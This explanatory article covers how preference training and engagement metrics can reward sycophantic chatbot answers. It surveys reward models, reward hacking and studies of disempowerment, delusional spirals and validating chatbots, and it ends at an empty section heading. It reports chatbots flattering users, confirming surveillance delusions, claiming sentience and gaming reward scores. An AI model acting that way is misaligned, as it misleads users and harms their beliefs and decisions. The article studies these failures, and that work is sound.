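# How user feedback and engagement metrics can reward chatbot answers that people like but that mislead them

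## How a chatbot is trained on what its users like

Chatbot companies adjust their chatbots partly according to how people react to the answers. A user can click a thumbs up or a thumbs down, choose between two drafts, send a heart emoji, or write back. The company records each of these actions, called user signals, as a sign that someone liked or disliked an answer. Developers use these signals in training and when deciding which version to release. Because people can like an answer that is wrong, or one that leaves them with a poorer understanding of their own situation, this training can reward misleading answers. The best-known result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when a different answer would be more accurate or serve the user better.

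Suppose a woman plans to quit her job and put her savings into a shop that sells cold-brew coffee by subscription, and she asks a chatbot whether the plan is sound. One possible reply calls the plan bold and well thought out, praises her for backing herself, and suggests three names for the shop. Another points out that the plan only works if customers stay for a year, that she has given no reason to think they will, and that she could try selling to fifty people before she resigns. She will probably give the thumbs up to the praise if she came for encouragement, though people who ask such questions to find flaws in their plans may well prefer the criticism. In either case, the company collects her opinion that night and will almost certainly never learn what she thinks of the reply a year later.

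### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with two stages that don't use feedback from users. In the first, pretraining, a developer has a neural network predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing and corrects it after each guess. The resulting model can continue any text, but it may follow a question with another question as readily as with an answer. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of how it updates the models in ChatGPT, describes this stage as training on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". If those responses include frank answers about weak business plans, the model becomes somewhat franker.

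Writing those ideal responses is slow. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this. Developers collect preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person preferred, and then train the chatbot to produce answers like the ones people picked.

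A typical form shows the rater two answers and a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference afterwards and keep only which answer won, so a slight preference for a flattering answer counts as much as a strong one.

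### Who does the judging

Much preference data comes from paid annotators, who work from long written instructions. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for such data costs about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks. The developer can choose the questions and the raters, and can discard careless work. But the annotators judge whatever they are instructed to judge, which may not be accuracy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. That makes sense for a product meant to entertain, but even careful, well-paid annotators following such instructions may not be judging what matters to someone who wants to know whether her plan will work.

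Other ratings come from users who volunteer them, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two drafts that the chatbot offers side by side. These users get no instructions and choose when to rate. They are also always rating answers to their own questions, whereas a developer can give the coffee question to an annotator with no savings at stake. Lambert, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open problem in data collection whether the person who writes a question should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy.

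Developers can also track what users do, without asking them for feedback. Meta recorded whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Other signals Lambert mentions are asking for a new answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. Developers can combine such behaviour across many people into an engagement metric, which measures how many people use a product, how often or how much. Data on behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret. The woman with the coffee plan, for example, might write back within ten minutes either to thank the chatbot for its praise or to argue with its criticism.

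Meta used all three sources, but Nie and colleagues made the annotators' preferences the main reward and gave user signals a supporting role, because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

### Turning choices into a score

A model produces too many answers during training for people to judge each one, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict human judgments. It takes a conversation and an answer and returns a single number.

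The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score s, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which converts any difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If the reward model scores the praise for the coffee plan at 1.5 and the criticism at 0.7, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% probability that a rater will choose the praise.

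The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores until these predictions match the recorded choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In this example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the praise and 1.17 if the rater chose the criticism. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. If 69 out of 100 raters pick the praise, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is 0.8. The calculation does not include the raters' reasons, which may have been that the praise was accurate, kind or just shorter.

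The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and no score means "true" or "good enough". The data have the same limit, because the winning answer is often just better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert notes, and both may be wrong.

Developers try to keep irrelevant features from affecting the reward model's scores. Meta filtered its generated pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model would not favor replies just for being long or full of emojis. A program can count words and emojis, but judging whether a compliment was deserved takes someone who knows the subject. Lambert accordingly ranks wordiness among the biases that are easier to detect and fix than sycophancy.

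User signals need slightly different treatment, because a thumbs up on one answer doesn't compare it with another. For these signals, Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate, for example, the probability that a reply will get a thumbs up or a further message within ten minutes.

### Training towards the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The chatbot drafts N answers to the same question, say sixteen, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes the chatbot itself only if the developer then fine-tunes it on the winning answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. Meta applied rejection sampling to real user conversations and rebuilt the set of examples for each new version of its model.

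In reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many repetitions, even a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot's answers.

Left to run freely, this process can carry the model a long way from the assistant that supervised fine-tuning produced. Developers hold it back with a penalty. From each answer's score they subtract a quantity that grows as the new model becomes more likely than the starting model to give that answer:

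adjusted reward = s(answer) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The averaged logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the praise for the coffee plan twenty times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.3, which lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.2. The penalty does not depend on what the answer says, so it discourages drift towards flattery and towards candour equally. If the starting model already flattered people, the penalty helps to preserve that.

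Developers need a brake like this because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In RLHF the target is the reward model's score, and reward hacking means raising that score without achieving what it was supposed to measure. Lambert writes that the score usually keeps climbing through training, while the answers improve for a time, level off and then get worse. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a chatbot against only one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other's.

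Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the decline without the cost of hiring people. They used a fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimised answers for the second model's score while tracking the first model's score. The first model's score followed differently shaped curves under reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, but both curves changed smoothly with the size of the second model.

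Such experiments measure how far a reward model's scores depart from the judgments it was built to predict. A better reward model reduces that gap but does not correct judgments that were mistaken to begin with. If the coffee entrepreneur would click on the praise tonight rather than the criticism, a reward model that predicted her clicks perfectly would still score the praise higher.

### The live test and the release

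Before release, developers test a candidate model in several ways. OpenAI lists automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, long informal sessions with in-house experts, and safety evaluations. If the candidate passes, the company runs an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

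Developers can use users' approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence that the training worked. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether it pleases them. This happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days for sycophancy. After releasing a new version, developers can use its conversations with users in the next round of training. Meta tested seven versions of its model internally before the public launch in July 2024, then released eight more, which it refined with the help of users' conversations.

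### What a rating can miss

The clearest case is a false answer. The chatbot tells the woman that she needs no food licence to sell coffee from her kitchen. She doesn't know whether this is true, but she clicks the thumbs up because the reply was quick and definite. Someone who looked up the rules could catch the error, but a rater in a hurry may not.

An answer can also feel profound or clear while leaving the reader confused. A shop owner reads four paragraphs on how her shop will turn a daily ritual into a relationship and feels that she finally understands her business, but she could not tell a friend what to do on Monday. A fact-checker would find little to correct because hardly anything in the reply is specific enough to be false. Lambert reports a related failure, in which models learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones. Someone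 would have to ask her to explain the plan to detect her confusion, because a thumbs up doesn't show whether she understood it.

Some conversations absorb a person emotionally and leave them worse informed. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, retell a press account of a user who slid from a speculative late-night chat into an all-consuming story. For days, the chatbot kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated, and requests for a sanity check became part of the story. The user might honestly have given any one of those replies a thumbs up, but the harm built up over many replies, so ratings of single answers cannot capture it. One press account shows that this can happen, but not how often.

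Anderson and colleagues say developers train on immediate reactions because a conversation's effects, such as regret or a better decision, may appear weeks later, when it is hard to tell which reply contributed to them. They grant that immediate ratings work well when a person can judge success right away, such as whether an answer followed instructions or whether code runs. They worry about relying on these ratings for conversations about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals.

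### The other rewards

User feedback is only one of the rewards used in current training. OpenAI also weighs whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company says its feedback data is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, towards written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company says the document has "a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic says the later stages of training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits those values.

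AI models now also do some of the judging. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and have an existing model compare the answers, though nobody outside the large companies knows the balance of human and AI judgments in their latest systems. For some tasks, neither a person nor a model has to pick the better answer, because a program can check it. The program can verify the answer to a mathematics problem or, in Lambert's example, whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g.

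Nobody can write such a program for the coffee plan, because whether the plan is sound depends on customers who have not signed up yet. A developer who wants to reward good advice about it has to rely on a judgment of the answer from an annotator, another model, or the woman who asked.

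## Checking real conversations: do users rate misleading ones highly?

A company that keeps its users' ratings can check whether misleading conversations score badly by comparing the ratings of conversations likely to have misled someone with the ratings of the rest. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this for Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the data came from the company. Users gave the potentially misleading conversations higher approval than average.

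### Three ways a conversation can mislead

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might press him, without his noticing, into putting economic needs first when he cares more about the forest. Or he might understand the facts and know what he values, but ask the chatbot to write his public comment because he is short of time, and send one that misstates his position.

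A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compared it to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about the illness, and so could harm the patient even if they never do.

Each conversation was rated none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For reality distortion potential, letting a mistaken statistic pass is mild, and confirming a user's belief in a government plot is severe. For value judgments, a user regularly asking the chatbot whether she is a good person is moderate. For actions, a user asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and handing over decisions across many parts of her life is severe.

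The reality scale depends mostly on what the chatbot asserts, but the other two depend heavily on how much the user delegates to it. So a conversation can rate as severe for action distortion even if all the advice in it was good.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 (about 7%). To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group. The researchers worked from these summaries, and nobody read the conversations themselves.

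Anthropic published approximate rates for each kind and level:

| Kind of distortion potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

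The chatbot most often distorted reality by validating what users already believed, and rarely by making things up outright. These beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations, users asked about glances, the timing of texts and choices of emoji, and Claude told them with great confidence that the other person was in love with them. In more severe cases, it answered claims of surveillance by relatives or intelligence agencies with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually sought this validation and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated.

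The reliability of these figures depends on the model that rated the conversations. The researchers compared its ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations, on the three kinds of distortion and four related scales, such as the user's emotional vulnerability. Of the 350 ratings, 74% matched exactly and 96% fell within one level. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rater who called everything mild would be within one level of every answer except "severe". The first screening step also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe. The rates are good enough to show that severe cases are uncommon and cluster in personal topics, but not to support fine comparisons.

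### What users gave a thumbs up

Because the December sample could not show what users thought of these conversations, Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They took 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with nearly equal numbers from each month except the last, and assessed them in the same way as the December sample.

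They then computed the positivity rate, the share of rated conversations that received a thumbs up:

positivity rate = thumbs up / (thumbs up + thumbs down)

The baseline rate across the whole sample was 79.8%. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for each of the three kinds. The difference could be at most about 20 percentage points, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

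One concern is that people rate different topics differently. A programmer whose code won't run has a clear reason to click thumbs down, but someone discussing her marriage may not, and most of the flagged conversations would be about marriage. The researchers checked for this and found a consistent pattern across topics.

The result probably reflects moderate cases more than severe ones. In the December sample, moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, and moderate action distortion was about fifty times as common. If the rated conversations were similar, the high ratings came mostly from people whose doubtful beliefs Claude had endorsed or who had handed over a few important decisions to Claude. The ratings are weaker evidence about the small number of people who believed that intelligence agencies were following them.

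### When the harm seemed to have happened

In conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, the researchers also looked for signs that it had occurred, which they call actualized disempowerment. In the December sample, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted their actions in 0.018%. They found no cases of actualized value judgment distortion. These figures probably undercount the harm, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

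In one group of about fifty cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and similar distortions. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most continued to hold these beliefs. In another group of about fifty, people had sent Claude's drafts to partners, relatives or romantic interests and regretted it, and some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me."

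Among conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs still scored above the baseline. Ratings were well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values.

This makes sense if a rating can only reflect what the user has noticed, as with the false advice about the coffee seller's food licence. Someone who regrets sending a text message can warn the developer with a thumbs down, but someone newly convinced that his colleagues are spying on him may give a thumbs up. The more firmly he believes it, the less likely he is ever to correct that rating.

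The split is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it results partly from how the categories were defined. A conversation counted as actualized action distortion only if the user expressed regret and linked it to the chatbot's influence. Users who have just done that are unlikely to rate the chatbot well, and Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to this regret. The signs that a user had adopted a false belief also included expressions of gratitude and sudden understanding, which naturally go with a thumbs up.

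The result for value judgments is especially uncertain because the researchers found no real examples of actualized value judgment distortion to check their test against while developing it. The test must have flagged some of the rated conversations, since the researchers report a positivity rate for them, but how many it flagged correctly is unknown.

An unnoticed error cannot lower a rating, and this hardly needs statistical proof. The data add real cases in which people took serious steps based on false beliefs and still approved of the conversation.

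### Do people prefer to be misled?

The more controversial interpretation of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is that users like these conversations because of the distortion. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may sometimes be true, but there are several other explanations.

Users' ratings apply to whole conversations. A woman might exchange sixty messages with Claude about her divorce, get sound help with the paperwork and the children's schedule, and also be told by Claude that her husband is a narcissist. Her thumbs up could be for any of it. She also can't rate a reply she didn't get, and she might have preferred a more careful answer about her husband.

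Another problem is that the instructions for rating reality distortion included whether the user had pushed back as a consideration, and described the severe level as one where the user rarely or never does. People who argue with a chatbot are presumably also more likely to click thumbs down. If so, the instructions tended to keep some dissatisfied users out of the flagged group, which would raise its positivity rate even if nobody enjoyed being misled. A lack of pushback is also a poor sign of sycophancy. In a later study of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without.

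Timing could also account for some of the difference. Ratings of all kinds improved over the fourteen months, with monthly figures averaging 77.3% before May 2025 and 82.7% from then on. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common, particularly after May. The flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users rated everything more generously, but the comparison used a single baseline for the whole period. If three quarters of them dated from May or later, their positivity rate would have been about 81.3%, or 1.5 points above the baseline, even with users rating them exactly like other conversations from the same months. An effect of this size could explain a small gap but not a large one.

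Most conversations never get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic expects that people are more likely to rate those that stand out as very helpful or very bad. Rating a conversation also shares its full text anonymously with the company, which might discourage someone who has just described a breakdown. The sample could easily miss people who were hurt and left, or who were quietly content.

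Some users may also want to hand over a decision, and may be right to. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and they mention a robust desire to defer as one possible reason for the high ratings. One group of users they rated as having moderate action distortion potential had Claude write complete news articles for online platforms, to detailed specifications. There may be plenty wrong with publishing such articles, and some of the users wanted theirs to evade AI detectors. But the users got exactly what they asked for, so a thumbs up from them is no sign that Claude misled them.

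The researchers also looked for a preference by checking whether a topic became more popular in months when its conversations carried more disempowerment potential. Across about fourteen months of rated conversations, the correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weak evidence that people choose topics according to how a chatbot behaves, because two quantities that both rise steadily for a year will correlate strongly whatever the cause. The researchers measured popularity as a topic's share of all rated conversations. They point out that users could dislike the distortion everywhere and still produce a positive correlation in the topics where they disliked it least, because those topics would lose the fewest conversations and so gain share.

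The thumbs data don't establish that people prefer misleading replies, because the replies weren't assigned at random. Users' preferences also may not carry over fully into training. When the same researchers tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. Still, if users had generally noticed and disliked these conversations, the ratings should have been lower than average, and they were not. A company that relied on thumbs down to find conversations in which its chatbot endorsed delusions would miss many of them.

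### People who reported delusional spirals

Sharma and colleagues had a very large sample but could only infer harm from the transcripts. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead began with 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some responded to a survey the researchers advertised. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Several had already appeared in news stories.

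Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. One participant came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot made comparisons to Einstein. Another decided to notify space agencies about a way of seeing into the future. One died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

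The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then processed every message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each relevant code fitted. Most codes applied to a message if they scored at least seven, but the most sensitive ones needed at least nine. The researchers also coded 560 examples by hand to check the results, and the model's codes matched those of the majority of human coders 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57.

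The chatbot often flattered users in these logs. It affirmed or encouraged them in 65% of its messages. In 37.5%, it claimed that the user or their ideas had grand significance. For example, it told one user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Both figures are averages across participants, so the heaviest users do not dominate them.

The 37.5% figure is very uncertain. Human coders checked thirteen messages that the model had marked as ascribing grand significance, and a majority agreed with the label on only four. If that proportion held throughout the logs, the true figure would be about 12%, though thirteen messages are far too few to calculate a proper correction. The coders also disagreed with each other about what counted as grand. The figure for affirmation is more reliable, since the coders confirmed fifteen of the eighteen messages the model had marked.

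Even with an accurate count, Moore and colleagues could not tell whether the flattery was unusual, because they had no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots without coming to harm, and they excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. GPT-4o may have been just as effusive with people who asked for a recipe. The logs show what was said in severe cases, but they can't be used to estimate how often flattery leads to one.

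The same logs do offer some evidence that the chatbots contributed to the delusions. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found endorsements of delusional beliefs in 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users'. They then compared two statistical models of how such endorsements spread, one allowing influence only from the user to the chatbot and the other allowing it in both directions. The two-way model fitted much better, as one would expect if each side were encouraging the other. This is still a pattern in observed conversations from a small and unusual group.

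Moore and colleagues also examined which kinds of message went with long conversations. For each code they fitted this equation to the individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (code present) + b₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The value e^b₁ estimates how many times as long the rest of the conversation is after a message with the code as after one without it at the same relative point. The estimate was more than 2 for romantic interest expressed by either the user or the chatbot, and more than 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Ascribing grand significance was also among the seven codes most strongly associated with longer conversations.

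The result shows only that romance, claims of sentience and grand praise are more common in long conversations, because the number of messages remaining at the halfway point of any conversation depends on its total length. The equation cannot separate two possible explanations: such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk for longer and draw out more of this behaviour.

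An engagement metric counts messages regardless of the direction of cause. The median conversation in these logs had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One participant's logs held 121,415 messages over 583 days, an average of about 208 a day, counting both the participant's and the chatbot's. A company that judged its chatbot by use alone would have recorded that person as one of its most satisfied customers.

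## Measuring liking and understanding separately in experiments

Users of Claude rated potentially misleading conversations highly, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether the chatbot's behaviour caused the high ratings. They build two or more versions of a chatbot, such as one that agrees with people and one that argues with them, and randomly assign each participant to one version. With enough participants, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the chatbot.

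The researchers then measure separately how much people liked the conversation and how it affected them. To measure liking, they ask whether people enjoyed it, thought it was good and would come back. To measure the effect, some researchers ask questions that have right answers, some look at what people decide or write afterwards, and some just ask people how much they learned. Only questions with right answers can show directly that someone came away with true beliefs, and few of the chatbot experiments include them.

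An experimenter could send a hundred people like the woman with the coffee plan to a flattering chatbot and another hundred to a critical one, collect their ratings, and then ask each person to list the plan's weak points. If the first group gave higher ratings and listed fewer weak points, the flattery would have caused both.

Several results below use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and about 69% of the time when d is 0.7. If there were no effect, the figure would be 50%.

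### Agreeing, arguing and the ordinary chatbot

In October 2026, *Computers in Human Behavior* published a 438-person experiment by Hall and Hart. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post written with AI help, describes the experiment. Each participant chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

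People who talked to the validating chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort.

Participants reported their own learning. Nobody tested what they knew about their problem afterwards or, as Lee points out, whether they made better decisions. The longer replies are observed behaviour, but a person who has just heard that she is wrong has more to type, whether she is reconsidering or defending herself. They also complicate the choice of engagement metric for a company, because counting words typed would have favoured the challenging chatbot, while asking users about returning would have favoured the validating one.

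The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and mental effort. If that holds up, people who have never asked a chatbot for agreement are already getting the effects of a validating one. But with three groups of about 146 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around d = 0.33 or more, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two chatbots. Lee reports the direction of each result but not its size, and the experiment covered a single conversation on one kind of topic.

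### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot takes someone's side in a dispute. They first measured how often chatbots do this. Their best-known figure, which is easy to misread, is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans" across 11 models.

The figure of 49 is in percentage points, so the usual wording, an increase of 49 per cent, understates the gap. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The chart in the paper labels each model's bar with its difference from that baseline, and the technology news site The Decoder gives these differences in percentage points, from 38 for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. The average on these requests was 48 points, which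 puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. An increase of 49 per cent would put them at 58%.

Both rates leave out answers that took no explicit stance, and these were common. The median model had 885 usable answers to 3,027 requests. The human answers came from professional columnists and from Reddit users whose replies were popular, and both groups may be blunter than a friend would be.

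The next three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and GPT-4o had given the opposite verdict. Participants read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

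| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801) | Real quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behaviour. The live chat was the closest to ordinary use and showed the smallest effects. In it, willingness to repair fell by 0.49, or about 10%.

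Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of those who had received the critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. The letters are better evidence than a rating on a scale, although apologising in an experiment is easier than apologising to a real flatmate.

The second experiment shows that an answer can sway people even when they rate it lower. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but a supportive reply swayed their judgment about as much either way.

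The live chat experiment had no neutral chatbot, which makes the results harder to interpret. According to the instructions in an earlier version under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Support may have made people stubborn, or condemnation may have made them contrite, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral chatbot, and report that people often read neutral replies as support.

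The live chat also had no verdict to check people's beliefs against. Someone who had behaved well and became surer of it was not misled, and may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because outsiders on a forum had judged them, though those judgments are still opinions.

The preference for support was consistent but modest, though training can amplify even a modest preference. In the live chat, participants rated the supportive chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher, a 9% increase. The critical chatbot must therefore have averaged about 5 out of 7, which is fairly high given that it was instructed to condemn the person rating it.

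### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Its five studies had 3,075 participants. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and each was instructed either to affirm the user's views, to present several perspectives, or to question the user's reasoning. Models tend to agree with users even without being told to, so the researchers ran the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove validating language.

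In the main study, 1,364 American adults talked either to one of these three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot were scheduled to have twelve conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm. The chatbots kept no memory from one conversation to the next.

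People liked the sycophantic chatbot best. Those who used it felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice than those who used either of the other two. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks.

Outside the conversations, the effects were small. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). This measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

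Several other expected harms did not appear. The sycophantic and neutral groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, felt about equally understood by the people in their lives, and scored almost identically on intellectual humility (d = 0.01), the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The sycophantic group was more certain of its views than the challenged group, but not more certain than the neutral group, so challenge may have lowered certainty more than flattery raised it.

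The title's claim about effort comes from a separate study that measured 592 people after a single conversation. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that it would take slightly more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). The effort finding is a prediction, since the researchers did not follow participants into the next conversation to see how much effort it took.

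In another study, 391 people rated the kinds of support the chatbots had given. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on recognising people's strengths (d = 0.73). There was no significant difference on practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). Users could apparently tell being comforted from being informed when asked about each, a distinction that a thumbs up doesn't record.

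In a study of 1,099 further participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or take that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. Part of the large difference that Cheng and colleagues found in their quarrel experiments may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people more conciliatory. The two teams asked different questions, though, so their results do not strictly conflict.

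When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, for three turns each, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. A developer who trained on the majority's choice would overlook the remaining 45%, who preferred a chatbot that did not simply take their side.

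*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. It points to a similar split between immediate and later effects, as talking to a chatbot can improve how people feel about the conversation while leaving them lonelier. This finding is about people's feelings and provides little evidence on whether their beliefs became less accurate.

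### Thirty decisions, some with right answers

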